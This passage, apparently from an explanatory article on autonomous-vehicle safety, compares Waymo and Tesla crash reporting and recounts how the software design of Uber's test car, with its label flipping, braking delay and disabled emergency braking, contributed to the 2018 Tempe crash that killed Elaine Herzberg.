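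| Places | In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. |
| Supervision | Waymo's rates cover cars with nobody at the wheel. Many of Tesla's cover cars with a driver or monitor. |
| Reporting | Waymo publishes its mileage and describes its crashes. Tesla has disclosed much less. |

Sensors may matter most for safety. Waymo found that its models' perception was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. A car that detects more pedestrians will hit fewer of them, whether its decisions come from a rule or a network. But good sensors are not enough. Fortune (2025) notes that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, also used lidar and radar, and stopped operating after a serious accident in San Francisco. In the same article, Thirumalai said that nobody could compare Waymo statistically with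 another system, because the companies don't share comparable safety measures.

### A pedestrian the car kept reclassifying

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how a system with explicit stages can fail in the connections between those stages. One of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

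The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept changing her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

The changes of label mattered because another stage of the software used the label to predict where she would go, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the label changed. The software needed at least two positions, recorded at different times, to calculate her speed and direction, so immediately after each change it could not detect that she was moving. The car therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, and did not detect that she was walking into its path until it was too late.

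Two other design decisions removed the remaining protection. Uber had made the software wait one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. At about 40 miles per hour, the car travels roughly 18 metres in a second. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which could have acted as an independent shield. The company relied on the test driver to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. The investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management.

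A single network trained end to end would not have had this fault, because it would have had no hand-written rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed. It might still have failed to detect Herzberg for some other reason. The explicit stages did help investigators reconstruct what the software had inferred at each moment and identify the rules responsible. Uber's engineers could have read the same rules before the crash. Afterward, Uber removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on.
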